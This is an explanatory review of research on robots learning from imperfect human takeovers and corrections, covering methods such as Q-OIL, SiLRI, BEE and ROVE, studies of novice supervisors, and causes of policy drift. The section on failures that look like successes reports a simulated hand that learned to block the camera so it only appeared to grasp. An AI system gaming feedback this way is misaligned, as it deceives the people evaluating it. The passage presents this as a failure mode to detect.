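Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how much time each action cost. In these tasks the robot gets a reward only when it finishes, so an action that leads to the goal in n steps has a value of roughly γⁿ. The software can work backwards from the value to n and compute

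score = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

Suppose γ is 0.99, the best action has a value of 0.904 and the person's action has a value of 0.740. These values correspond to 10 and 30 steps, so the person's action scores 30 divided by 10, or 3. The reference policy scores 1 by definition. Takeover actions scored 3.16 on average, and full demonstrations scored 1.91. Over whole takeovers, 83 percent made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 percent left the robot further from its goal than when the takeover began.

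Part of the gap between takeovers and demonstrations may come from where they start. Someone giving a demonstration begins with the robot in a normal position, while someone taking over often has to start from a bad grasp or an awkward angle.

All these figures come from a learned network, which can be wrong. Close to the goal, small errors change the score a lot. One step away, the best action has a value of 0.99, and an error of 0.02 would raise its score from 1 to 3. The average of 3.16 is also surprisingly high. If the best policy could undo a wrong movement, that movement would add about two steps, so someone who made one ten steps from the goal would score 1.2. Many takeovers may have happened near the goal, people may have made mistakes that were hard to undo, such as dropping an object, or the network's errors may have inflated the scores.

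The reference policy also has its own way of doing the task. If it grasps an object from the left and a person grasps it from the right, the network may undervalue a good movement. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences in strategy explain why the robot's final policy often preferred actions other than the person's, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time.

The score also measures only speed. The detour around the laptop takes six seconds instead of four, so it would score about 1.5, even though it is what the owner wants.

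### What novices did

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* includes people with much less experience. Of its 27 participants, 11 had little or no experience with AI, robotics or similar simulations, 11 had moderate experience but had never used the study's simulator, and five had substantial experience.

Participants supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next. The robot ran on navigation software instead of a learned policy, and nobody retrained it. The results therefore concern people's judgement about when and how to help, not what a robot learns from their help.

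Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They responded to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by itself.

The amount of area the robot explored after a novice intervened did not differ significantly from the amount it explored alone (p = 0.13), but it explored significantly more after people in the other groups intervened. Some novices made the robot's performance worse. In the first tunnel, novices and people with moderate experience often directed the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. In the third tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Its only serious mistake there was a wrong turn near the end, which few people noticed.

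Novices were nevertheless as confident in their interventions as the experienced participants. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the group in between. Only 19 people, seven of them novices, answered this question, but the result suggests that a beginner's confidence should not count as evidence that a correction is good.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice when it needed some. The researchers describe this preference as especially strong among novices, but also report that expertise had no significant effect on it.

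The statistics make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The 27 participants made 108 interventions, and the analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation), as it would if 108 different people had each intervened once. But one person's four interventions are likely to resemble each other, and a test that allowed for this would have only 24 degrees of freedom for comparing the groups. The differences are also uncertain because the experienced group had five members.

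The comparison with the robot alone also appears to rest on only four runs without help, one per tunnel. Its degrees of freedom imply 112 observations, of which 108 would be the interventions. With so few unassisted runs, the test could easily have missed a real benefit or harm from the novices' interventions.

### Simulated people and real ones

How a simulated person behaves can change which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 training runs. They ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated people.

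When the simulated person stepped in after a lack of progress, the methods ranked in the same order as with real people. Simulating a person who reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and simulating one who stepped in at random made HIL-SERL look better. With the real people, neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned the tasks in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, simulated people reacted to bad actions, and RLIF clearly outperformed HG-DAgger. The two results come from different tasks and amounts of training, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show why a method's success with simulated people is weak evidence that it will work with real people.

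Teegavarapu and colleagues' own simulated person needs more testing too. The perfect match covers only six methods, and three of them are closely related, being Q-OIL and two versions of it, one without imitation and one without its bonus. The simulated person also steers with a partly trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70 percent of the time, and such a policy may make different mistakes from a person with a joystick.

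### Rewarding the takeover without rewarding the mistake

If takeovers are often poor, the robot shouldn't copy them closely, but they can still lead it to useful places that it would take a long time to find alone. Q-OIL therefore adds a small bonus to the reward for every step a person steers. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try similar actions, while the ordinary task reward shows whether they work.

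A simple bonus would have a bad side effect. Suppose the coffee arm turns towards the laptop at step 1, the owner steers it back at step 2, and the cup arrives at step 3, earning a reward of 1. The arm could have started the detour at step 1 and delivered the cup at step 2. The discount γ is 0.9, the bonus is 0.5, and the policy has already learned to make the owner's movement at step 2.

| Action | Value without a bonus | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's second critic |
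|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: turn towards the laptop | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Step 2: steer back, as the owner did | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Step 3: deliver the cup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1: start the detour instead | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With one critic, the bonus raises the value of step 2 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40. The value of step 1 depends on what follows, so it becomes 0.9 × 1.40 = 1.26, which is more than the detour is worth. The arm would learn to head for the laptop because that leads to a situation where a person once helped.

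Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The second critic adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

second critic's target = task reward + bonus + γ × (task critic's value of the next step)

Step 2 still gets 1.40, which encourages the arm to steer away from the laptop once it is heading there. But step 1 gets 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the detour remains the better choice. The policy learns from the second critic and also, with a small weight of 0.1, from imitating the person's actions.

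The researchers usually set the bonus at 0.025. In the coffee example, the problem arises only if the bonus exceeds 0.1, but a real takeover lasts many steps, and each step earns the bonus. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

Every takeover step earns the same bonus, including those that take the robot further from its goal. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that this does no lasting harm, because people take over less often as the robot improves, so takeover steps become a smaller share of the stored data. In a short training run, though, these steps may still be a large share of the data at the end.

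In the simulated tests with four real people, Q-OIL succeeded more often than the existing methods and needed fewer takeovers. On a real Franka arm, one person supervised the training for three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. The paper reports that Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher, with nearly 30 percent less human effort. The researchers tested the policies on only 10 or 20 attempts per task, so the smallest differences could amount to one or two attempts.

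Q-OIL was also used to improve a VLA on a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the same method without the bonus never succeeded. When the task was pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the bonus and three of ten without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training on the backpack task, compared with 36 without the bonus. Each method seems to have been trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to variation between runs.

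Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest simulated corrector, one that succeeded only 42 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the task. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated corrector always succeeded. Q-OIL is therefore promising for beginners, but none of the experiments tested it with people identified as beginners.

### Copying people where they are consistent

Another approach is to copy people only in situations they handle reliably. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed that people moved in much the same way each time they picked up a decorative Chinese knot, but their movements varied widely when they hung it on a small hook.

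Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the actions people have taken. For any state, the curve gives an average human action and a spread. The policy should stay close to the average where the spread is small, but it can move further away where the spread is large. A number λ, which the software learns for each state, enforces this limit. Training minimises

loss = [−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × |a − average human action|²] / (1 + λ(s))

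When λ is 0, only the value of the action counts, and when it is 3, imitation gets three quarters of the weight. The software raises λ when the policy goes beyond the limit and lowers it otherwise.

After an hour of training on a real arm, SiLRI hung up the knot every time, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40 percent as poor takeovers accumulated in its data. On the cabinet-opening task, SiLRI reached about 90 percent success in 15 minutes, and two other reinforcement-learning methods, including HIL-SERL, took 10 to 20 minutes longer to reach that level. HG-DAgger often did well in the first ten minutes, so copying even imperfect corrections can be useful early in training.

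The paper also compares a skilled operator with an unskilled, error-prone one. To push a T-shaped block into place, the skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. Over the last ten minutes of an hour's training, SiLRI succeeded about 74 percent of the time across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent at the end, with a lower confidence limit of 40 percent. This is one of the few direct tests of operator skill on a physical robot, but it used only one person and one training run at each skill level.

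The operators followed a set procedure for when to intervene, because the researchers had found that stepping in at every small mistake made the policy too reliant on help. The novices in the tunnel study stepped in early, so beginners without such a procedure might get worse results.

People can also be consistent in one part of a movement and inconsistent in another. In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a separate project involving the robot maker AgiBot, an operator corrected a robot arm as it plugged a charger into a phone. The corrections varied about three times as much in the arm's most variable joint as in its most consistent one.

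BEE starts from a VLA's planned action and predicts how a person would correct it, with a separate spread for each joint. It then limits

deviation = average over all joints of (robot's action − predicted correction)² / spread²

Suppose the robot's action differs from the prediction by 0.2 in each of two joints. A joint with a spread of 0.1 contributes 4 to the sum, while one with a spread of 0.3 contributes only 0.44. The same difference counts nine times as much in the joint that people correct more consistently. In the other joint, the policy has more freedom to find a better movement through reinforcement learning.

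Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for the VLA before training. RLT, which trains on the corrections without modelling their consistency, reached 57.5 percent with the same amount of robot data. Each figure averages 60 attempts per task. On the charging task, RLT reached 96.7 percent with about three times as much data collected during training, so much of BEE's advantage there is that it learns faster. Copying the corrections with DAgger lowered the VLA's success on that task from 90 to 63 percent. The corrections came from "a human operator" whose experience the paper does not state.

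SiLRI and BEE both treat consistency as a sign of reliability, but a beginner can make the same mistake every time. If someone always grasps a cup too high, the software will keep the policy close to that grasp. Conversely, if several people in a household corrected the robot in different but equally good ways, their corrections would look inconsistent and the software would give them less influence.

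### The first moments of a takeover

Taking over a humanoid robot is difficult even for highly skilled operators. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, the humanoid copies the body and hand movements of an operator in a motion-capture system. Before taking over, the operator sees the robot's surroundings through a headset and tries to match its posture. Even so, operators often hesitated at first, pulled a hand back, or spent time getting used to the robot's position.

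ROVE is designed to keep the robot from learning this hesitation. It divides each attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment period and the recovery that follows. The robot loses 1 point for each step. It loses another 500 points if it fails alone, or at the end of the adjustment period if a person takes over.

If an operator adjusts for 40 steps and then finishes the task in another 100, the recovery starts at a value of about −100, while the adjustment starts at about −640. Everything before the recovery therefore looks like part of a failure, and the robot doesn't learn to treat the operator's hesitation as a good correction.

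The recordings also mix good and bad ways of continuing from similar situations. If half lead to −100 and half to −500, an ordinary critic would learn the average, −300. ROVE gives more weight to the better outcomes, which raises the estimate to −220 at the setting the researchers used. The software then labels the 30 percent of movements with the highest estimated advantage as good. The policy trains on all the movements and their labels, and when it runs, the software steers it towards movements like those labelled good.

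This critic evaluates situations instead of robot actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The researchers recorded 180 such videos for each task, half of which showed failures. The videos helped the critic recognise when the robot had erased only part of the writing on a whiteboard.

Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard (20 attempts) and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread into a toaster (30 attempts). HG-DAgger, which copied all the human actions, ended up worse than the starting policy on both tasks and often hesitated as the operators had.

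When the researchers moved the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65 to 50 percent. That is a difference of only three attempts out of 20, so it is weak evidence that the timing of the penalty matters. The paper lists a drop of 30 percentage points from the best version, but those two versions also differ in how far ahead the software looks.

### When the reward is imperfect too

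Q-OIL, SiLRI, BEE and ROVE all use the task reward to decide when the robot should depart from what a person did. If the coffee arm's reward function has no term for laptops, it scores the owner's detour around one like slow steering. Q-OIL would favour the detour at first, but the task reward would gradually outweigh it as takeovers became rarer. SiLRI and BEE keep the policy close to consistent corrections, so they might preserve the detour if the owner always steered it the same way.

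*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents ICoPro, a method that assumes both the person and the reward can be wrong. Instead of taking over live, a person reviews short recordings of what the program did and can choose a moment and give a better action. This removes the need to react quickly, which should help beginners.

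The software first adjusts its action values until the corrected action's value exceeds every alternative's by a fixed margin. For example, if "left" has a value of 2.0, "straight" has 2.5 and the margin is 0.5, a correction to "left" changes the values until "left" is at least 0.5 higher than "straight". The software then trains on the imperfect reward while continuing to enforce the margin. In situations that nobody has corrected, it treats its own earlier choices as corrections, which makes learning more stable and reduces the number of corrections people must give.

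Most of the tests used simulated correctors in Atari games and a simple highway simulator. ICoPro performed well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, the trained program could do significantly better than the corrector.

The researchers also tested ICoPro with fewer than 500 corrections from real people. On the highway, the car trained this way crashed in 22 percent of runs, compared with 41 percent for a program that only copied the corrections. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the reward did not properly credit the player for saving divers. With people's corrections, ICoPro saved 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for a program that only copied them and 1.9 for a simulated corrector trained on the game's reward.

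The *Seaquest* result is the closest to the laptop case, because people's corrections taught the program to do something the reward had left out. However, the program had at most 18 actions, and picking one while looking at a recording is much easier than steering a moving arm.

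## What helps a beginner give a better correction?

Q-OIL and SiLRI help robots learn from poor takeovers. The alternative is to help people give better corrections, for example by telling them what went wrong or sharing control while they steer.

Researchers judge help for beginners by asking people whether they liked it, checking whether their corrections got better, and retraining the robot to see whether it improves. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. People may like an interface that makes no difference to their corrections, and better corrections may have little effect on the retrained policy.

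### Explaining why the robot failed

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help people on Mechanical Turk work out what went wrong. Participants watched a simulated robot get stuck while moving an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. There were six possible causes, such as something blocking the robot's view of the carton or the carton being too far away. Participants had to identify the cause and a solution, first for six failures without help and then for 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

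The group given the simplest explanation learned only that the robot could not find the object. Other groups also learned why (the object was hidden from view), what the robot had last done successfully (scanned the area), or both. People who learned why improved more at identifying the cause than people who got no explanation (p = 0.001) or heard only about the robot's actions (p = 0.014).

This is unsurprising, because the explanation more or less stated the cause. Finding a solution is a better test, but the evidence for it is weaker. People who learned the reason improved more than those without an explanation (p = 0.007), but the overall effect of including the reason was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of this research, reports a clearer benefit for choosing a solution.

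Some people in van Waveren and colleagues' kitchen study might have written better rules if the robot had explained why it failed. To do that, a robot must first identify the cause. Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write explanations from a robot's data, and its explanations were right 82 percent of the time on average in a new office setting. The best version helped people identify causes about as well as handwritten explanations did. Its benefit for finding solutions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

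The two experiments included 70 and 41 people after the researchers excluded anyone who got all of the first six failures right, assuming they weren't novices. A robotics student who made one mistake would still have been included. The researchers didn't retrain a robot on the participants' answers.

### Showing a scene in which the robot succeeds

Sometimes neither the robot nor its owner can identify why it failed. If the coffee arm was trained only with silver laptops, it may carry the cup straight over a red one. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) would show the owner the same desk with a silver laptop, where the arm takes the detour. Comparing this example, called a counterfactual, with the failure suggests that the laptop's colour is the problem.

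To find a counterfactual, the software needs one demonstration of the right behaviour. It then changes the colours or shapes of objects in the scene, or removes objects, and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest number of edits that satisfies

|policy's action − person's action| < ε

at every step, where ε is a small tolerance. The person then decides whether the edited property should matter. If the owner says that colour is irrelevant, the software copies the demonstration into scenes with laptops of other colours and trains the policy on all of them. The most complex test environment had 81 colours, so a single demonstration could stand in for dozens.

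In a pilot study, five people tried to pick out the properties that mattered without seeing counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. The main study had 20 participants aged 18 to 35, about a quarter with a technical background. Each diagnosed 12 failures in three simulated environments. They were significantly more accurate with counterfactuals in all three environments (p < 0.001), especially in the most complex one.

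Peng and colleagues describe this as a comparison between groups, but according to their procedure, people saw the failure first and then the counterfactual. If the same people answered both times, some of the improvement may have come from getting a second try.

When the edited property did matter for the task, people recognised this 79 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the robot could have learned to ignore something important. The method also needs a list of properties that might matter and a way to edit them realistically, which would be difficult in a cluttered home.

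### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

Most people in the tunnel study wanted the robot to ask for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way for a robot to work out what to ask about.

Suppose the owner guides the coffee arm across the desk three times, with the cup at heights of 19, 20 and 21 centimetres and at distances of 10, 30 and 50 centimetres from the laptop. The variance is 1 for height and 400 for distance. The steady height suggests that the owner was paying attention to it. The distance may have varied because the owner doesn't care about the laptop, or because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and we can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

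Some features vary more than others, so the software compares each feature's variance with the variances from simulated demonstrators who either pursued or ignored that feature. Suppose a variance of 400 is six times as likely when someone ignores the distance as when they pursue it. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the owner ignored the distance is 6/7, or about 86 percent. After a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, the software compares all combinations of ignored features this way. The robot then names the feature that remains uncertain and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

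The software learns the reward from both sets of demonstrations in the same way as FLEX, but with an extra factor β for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to feature φᵢ, and θᵢ is again the feature's weight. For the laptop, β is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones. The reverse is true for the other features, so the owner can be careless about the cup's height in the new demonstrations without teaching the robot that height doesn't matter.

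Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm, which they guided by hand. They rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so they were not really beginners. Each gave three demonstrations for each of two features under three conditions:

| Before demonstrating, people | Change in reward score | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a simple request | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
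| Watched the robot's attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Heard which feature the robot was unsure about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The score measures how good the learned reward's highest-ranked paths really were, relative to the range of all the test paths, so an increase of 0.021 is about 2 percent of that range. Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), but the differences in workload and preference were not significant.

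Most of the improvement came from the β values. Without them, the demonstrations people gave after being told the feature lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers used the same weighting for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore helped mainly because the software had information about what people were concentrating on.

People who heard that the robot was unsure about the laptop did not give clearly better demonstrations. On average, they kept the arm hardly any further from the laptop. Some tried to show a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people the intended behaviour as well. Watching the robot's attempt alone was not enough, because people often misjudged which feature was the problem.

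The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, and they told participants all the task's goals beforehand. They used only simulations to test whether the robot could find the right feature. In those simulations, asking about the features it identified generally worked better than asking about random ones.

### How a robot's mistakes change people's feedback

People also adjust their feedback without being prompted. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed 62 online participants six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm succeeded in two videos, and in the other four it made a mistake, such as dropping onion outside the bowl or adding dishwasher pods.

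For each video, 32 participants could either rate the robot "good" or "bad" or choose an instruction such as "move to left". The other 30 typed whatever they wanted. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback was about.

| After a mistake, compared with a success | People with fixed options | People who typed |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Longer | No clear difference |
| Part of the video marked | Shorter | Somewhat shorter |
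| Level of detail | More instructions, fewer ratings | Longer comments |

People with fixed options spent more time on more serious mistakes and marked a shorter part. These results suggest a simple way to improve learning from approval, which is to let people mark the relevant moment themselves when they review a recording. TAMER and COACH currently have to infer which actions a button press refers to.

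The dishwasher pods were a partial exception, since people rated the robot "bad" more often after this mistake than after others. One participant explained that the robot's problem was "not knowing a concept", which is hard to teach with movement instructions. So a beginner may give a less informative correction because the interface offers no suitable alternative.

People who typed their feedback found their interface more expressive than people who chose from fixed options did (p = 0.011), but not significantly easier to use. Many comments described the mistake without suggesting what to do instead, so Huang and colleagues propose that the robot could ask a follow-up question.

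The researchers did not check whether the longer or more detailed feedback was more accurate, and they did not train a robot on it. The p-values are only approximate because the researchers used statistical tests designed for separate groups, but each person watched both successes and mistakes.

### Teaching the teacher

Beginners might also do better with some instruction before they start. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz had people teach a robot a concept and found that the way people naturally taught was worse than the best strategy in several ways. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to get people to use the best strategy, and those who did taught the robot much faster.

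For *Teaching People How to Teach Robots* (2014), Cakmak and Takayama left 30 people alone with a two-armed PR2 robot and a one-page manual. Some also got a written tutorial or a video of under four minutes. The participants taught the robot four skills, including folding a towel, by moving its arms into position and telling it to save each pose.

The video worked best, although Cakmak and Takayama think its effect may be superficial because trial and error was still important. The tutorial could cause problems when the robot misheard a command. This is indirect evidence about corrections, because people were teaching new skills and the robot only replayed the saved poses.

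More recent studies often include some instruction but don't test its effect. Chisari et al. and Zou et al. each gave novices about five minutes of introduction or practice, but neither had a comparison group that began correcting the robot without it.

### Sharing control during a takeover

BlenDAgger, from Smith and colleagues, helps people while they steer by combining their commands with the policy's:

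executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

At α = 0 this is an ordinary takeover, and at α = 1 the policy has full control. Leaving out some smoothing over time, the software calculates

α = f(S) × f(C)
f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − M − 0.5)))

S measures how closely the two actions agree in direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). C is the policy's confidence, which is higher when the current situation resembles its training data. M is how hard the person pushes the controller, from 0 to 1. The software calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation.

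Suppose the coffee arm's policy has a confidence of 0.9 and the owner pushes gently, at 0.2:

| Difference in direction | Policy's share of control |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 45 degrees | 46% |
| 90 degrees | Less than 1% |

An owner who steers left while the policy heads straight for the laptop therefore gets nearly full control. Once the policy also steers left, it regains some control. Pushing the controller all the way gives the owner nearly full control even if the policy is steering in the same direction.

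The 14 novices finished successful attempts faster with blending and spent fewer steps steering. The Bayes factors were 13 and 20, meaning the data were that many times as likely if the methods differed as if they didn't. The robot also entered situations very unlike its training data less often.

However, people did not seem to prefer blending. The results for workload and willingness to intervene were inconclusive. Blending made the robot's movement 57 percent smoother when control switched between the person and the robot, but people did not rate it as smoother.

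### Did the retrained robot do better?

| Help | Did people like it more? | Were the corrections better? | Did the robot do better after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the failure (Das and colleagues) | Not reported | Better diagnosis; weaker evidence for solutions | Not tested |
| Counterfactuals (Peng and colleagues) | Not reported | Better diagnosis | Only in simulation, with demonstrations from software |
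| Naming the feature (Merker and colleagues) | No clear preference | More focused, but not clearly better | Slightly better reward; no policy retrained |
| Typing freely instead of choosing from fixed options (Huang and colleagues) | More expressive, not clearly easier | Not measured | Not tested |
| Blending (Smith and colleagues) | No clear difference | Faster, with less steering | Yes, in three of four comparisons |

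Peng and colleagues retrained their simulated policies without the participants' own demonstrations. Participants' accuracy determined only how often the software varied the right property. The policies learned more efficiently at the accuracy people reached with counterfactuals than at the accuracy they reached without them. A better diagnosis can therefore help in training, but the experiment doesn't show that a beginner could complete the whole process.

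Smith and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they retrained policies for a real robot on novices' corrections. The two tasks were scooping almonds into a bag without spilling any and putting a can in a cupboard. Each novice worked on one task and corrected two policies, the original and one that the researchers had already improved with their own corrections.

Training on the novices' blended corrections improved performance in all four cases. Training on their ordinary takeovers instead reduced the success rate at scooping almonds to zero in both cases.

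In a simulated coffee-making task, sharing control seemed to matter more than the exact formula for sharing it. After three rounds of corrections by experienced users, the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time with ordinary takeovers, 15 percent with a fixed equal split of control and 27 percent with the full method.

The novices' corrections were not used for several rounds of retraining. The improved policy they worked with had learned from the researchers' corrections, so the study can't show whether a robot would keep improving if only beginners corrected it.

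## When do corrections fail, and why do policies drift?

Smith and colleagues retrained their robot once on each novice's corrections, but an owner might correct a robot every week for years. Some corrections fail because of how the software interprets them. A rule may loop or work in only one kitchen, a reward may encourage the robot to move back and forth, and a reward function may lack the feature that matters or include irrelevant ones. Other corrections fail even when the software works as intended, because the person can't see the fault, two people want different things, or the correction makes something else worse.

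Over many rounds, these problems can also cause drift, a gradual change in the robot's behaviour that nobody intended.

### Failures that look like successes

People can correct only the faults they see. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's choices between short videos. People wanted the hand to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. More choices from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick.

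A learned critic can make a similar mistake on a physical robot. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that critics from two earlier methods could give credit for empty grasps when a robot assembled a phone. These critics learn how well the attempts in the stored data turned out on average. If a person often took over after an empty grasp and finished the task, the data would show empty grasps followed by success. ALOE's critic instead estimates what would happen if the current policy carried on, and gave credit to the movements that approached and grasped the part.

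People also miss faults in plain view. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, not the team that developed the steering framework), 60 people from a university community supervised a real robot arm whose task was to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm to a different hole. The researchers had secretly planned all 64 attempts so that the arm would fail at a quarter of them for half the participants and at three quarters for the rest.

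People failed to correct 2.8 percent of the good robot's failures and 11.3 percent of the poor robot's, although they believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the good robot too much. They suggest that people may have given the poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it was too late.

Finding failures that look like successes requires a check that neither the person giving feedback nor the training software relied on. For the simulated hand, a second camera or an attempt to lift the object would have been enough.

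### Two good teachers and a bad route

Two people can each give good corrections and still train a bad policy together. Suppose one owner steers the coffee arm 30 centimetres to the left of the laptop's centre and the other steers it 30 centimetres to the right, equally often. Many policies learn by minimising the average squared distance from the corrections:

| Route the policy learns | Average squared error |
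|---|---|
| 30 cm to the left | (0² + 60²) / 2 = 1,800 |
| 30 cm to the right | (60² + 0²) / 2 = 1,800 |
| Straight over the laptop | (30² + 30²) / 2 = 900 |

When two owners correct a robot with different detours, the route that best fits both sets of corrections lies between them, where neither owner wanted the robot to go. A policy that models its actions with a single bell curve has the same problem, because the centre of the curve lies between the two detours. A diffusion policy can avoid this by learning both routes.

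People sometimes favour one of several equally good routes. For *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students to approve or disapprove of a program's moves in two small grid worlds. In one, the program could reach the goal by a safe route or by an equally good one that ran past some pits. Six students preferred the safe route, mostly because the program was less likely to fall into a pit, and the other four had no preference. In the other world, the routes looked identical and nobody had a preference.

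The researchers then used simulated teachers to train programs by policy shaping. In the world with pits, programs learned fastest when the teacher approved only of the safe route. Their average reward stayed significantly below the best possible until episode 109 when the teacher approved only of the risky route, and until episode 177 when it approved of every good route. Approving of several routes can therefore slow learning even if every approval is correct. But in a larger version of the other world, which had many good routes, programs learned slowest when the teacher approved of a single path. The averaging problem can't arise in this study, because a grid world has no move halfway between left and right.

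In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), several simulated users, each a program with fixed preferences, correct the same simulated robot. In one task, the users disagree about which of two gaps in a wall the robot should take. In another, they disagree about whether a three-jointed arm should carry an object with its elbow up or down. The arm's success rate fell from 92 percent before any corrections to 60 percent after corrections from two users who both wanted it to succeed. The paper doesn't separate the effect of their disagreement from other causes.

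An engineer could test whether different people's corrections conflict by training a separate copy of the policy on each person's corrections. If each copy works but a policy trained on all the corrections fails, the corrections probably conflict.

### Repairing one case and damaging another

Correcting a robot's movement near a laptop can also change how it moves near other objects on the desk. Suppose the policy moves the arm sideways, away from the nearest object, by w millimetres per step times a score for how much that object looks like a laptop. The laptop scores 1, and the metal tray where the cup belongs scores 0.6. If corrections raise w from 0 to 10, the arm moves away from the laptop by 10 millimetres per step when it is near the laptop, but it also moves away from the tray by 6 millimetres per step when it is near the tray.

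Training robots to copy human takeovers has sometimes made them worse at the corrected task, as in the tests of BEE and ROVE. The best measurements of damage to other tasks come from studies that taught VLAs new tasks by demonstration. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a simulated robot reached 93 percent success on its new tasks, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8 to 16.6 percent, and it failed every attempt at six of them.

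*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting by retesting every earlier task after each new one. If a robot succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time just after learning it, 80 percent after learning one more task and 70 percent after learning two, the average loss is 15 percentage points. When two VLAs were trained on simulated tasks one after another, the average loss was 56 to 76 points, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

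A VLA can also lose knowledge inherited from its original vision-language model. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training a model only on robot recordings reduced its score on a test of visual understanding from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. The test asks yes-or-no questions about pictures, so a score this low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers.

None of these figures come from human corrections. A correction usually concerns a task the robot can already do, so it may require a smaller change and cause less forgetting. But most studies of corrections retest only the corrected task, so they don't measure forgetting on other tasks.

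### Faults at the handover

Taking control of a robot can itself cause a failure. *ROVE* cites *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) on this problem. *Hand-in-the-Loop* describes a robot with two arms and two hands, each with 21 controllable movements, and an operator who wears finger-tracking gloves. In an ordinary takeover, the robot's hand immediately copies the operator's. If the robot is holding a drill and the operator's hand is open, the robot drops the drill.

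Li and colleagues have the robot copy only how the operator's hand has moved since the takeover. For a single finger joint, the idea is

new angle = robot's angle at takeover + (operator's angle now − operator's angle at takeover)

If the robot's finger is bent by 60 degrees and the operator's by 10, an ordinary takeover moves the robot's finger to 10 degrees. With the new method, the robot's finger stays at 60. If the operator then bends their finger to 15, the robot's moves to 65. The full method works with fingertip positions and also prevents the robot's fingers from colliding.

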